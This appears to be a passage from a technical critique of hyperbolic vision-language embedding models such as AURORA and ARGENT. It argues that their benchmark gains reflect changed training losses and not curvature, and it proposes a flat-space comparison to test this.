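The smaller of the two AURORA models had 41.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 37.6% for ARGENT, the next best. It also had the highest accuracy in the comparison on 13 of 16 classification datasets, and did better on the WordNet measures. These results are good evidence for the new training method but not for curvature, because AURORA changes the matching loss, the ordering loss and the use of mismatched pairs all at once.

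AURORA's embeddings may also not lie where curvature is strong. To stop lengths from collapsing, AURORA adds the penalty ‖x‖² − log ‖x‖, which is smallest at a length of 0.71. At that length, the exponential map stretches a vector by about 7% if c is 1 and by less than 1% if c is 0.1. The other losses could push embeddings farther out, but Byrman and colleagues found that ARGENT, which uses the same penalty, is nearly flat. A Euclidean version of AURORA with the same losses would show whether curvature contributes anything.

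Curvature has a proven advantage when the tree is known and there are few dimensions, as in Bansal and Benton's five-dimensional embeddings of WordNet. MERU and HyCoCLIP typically have 512 dimensions, and a flat space that large already has plenty of room. In Byrman and colleagues' runs of PHyCLIP, the curvature of all 64 hyperbolic spaces fell to the lower limit, even though each has only eight dimensions and so might seem more likely to benefit.

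These results leave open whether a vision-language model could benefit from stronger curvature, because none of the trained models in the two audits stayed in the region where curvature matters. Researchers could test this by training a model with few dimensions, keeping √c ‖x‖ above 1 throughout, and comparing it with a Euclidean model that has the same losses and number of dimensions.
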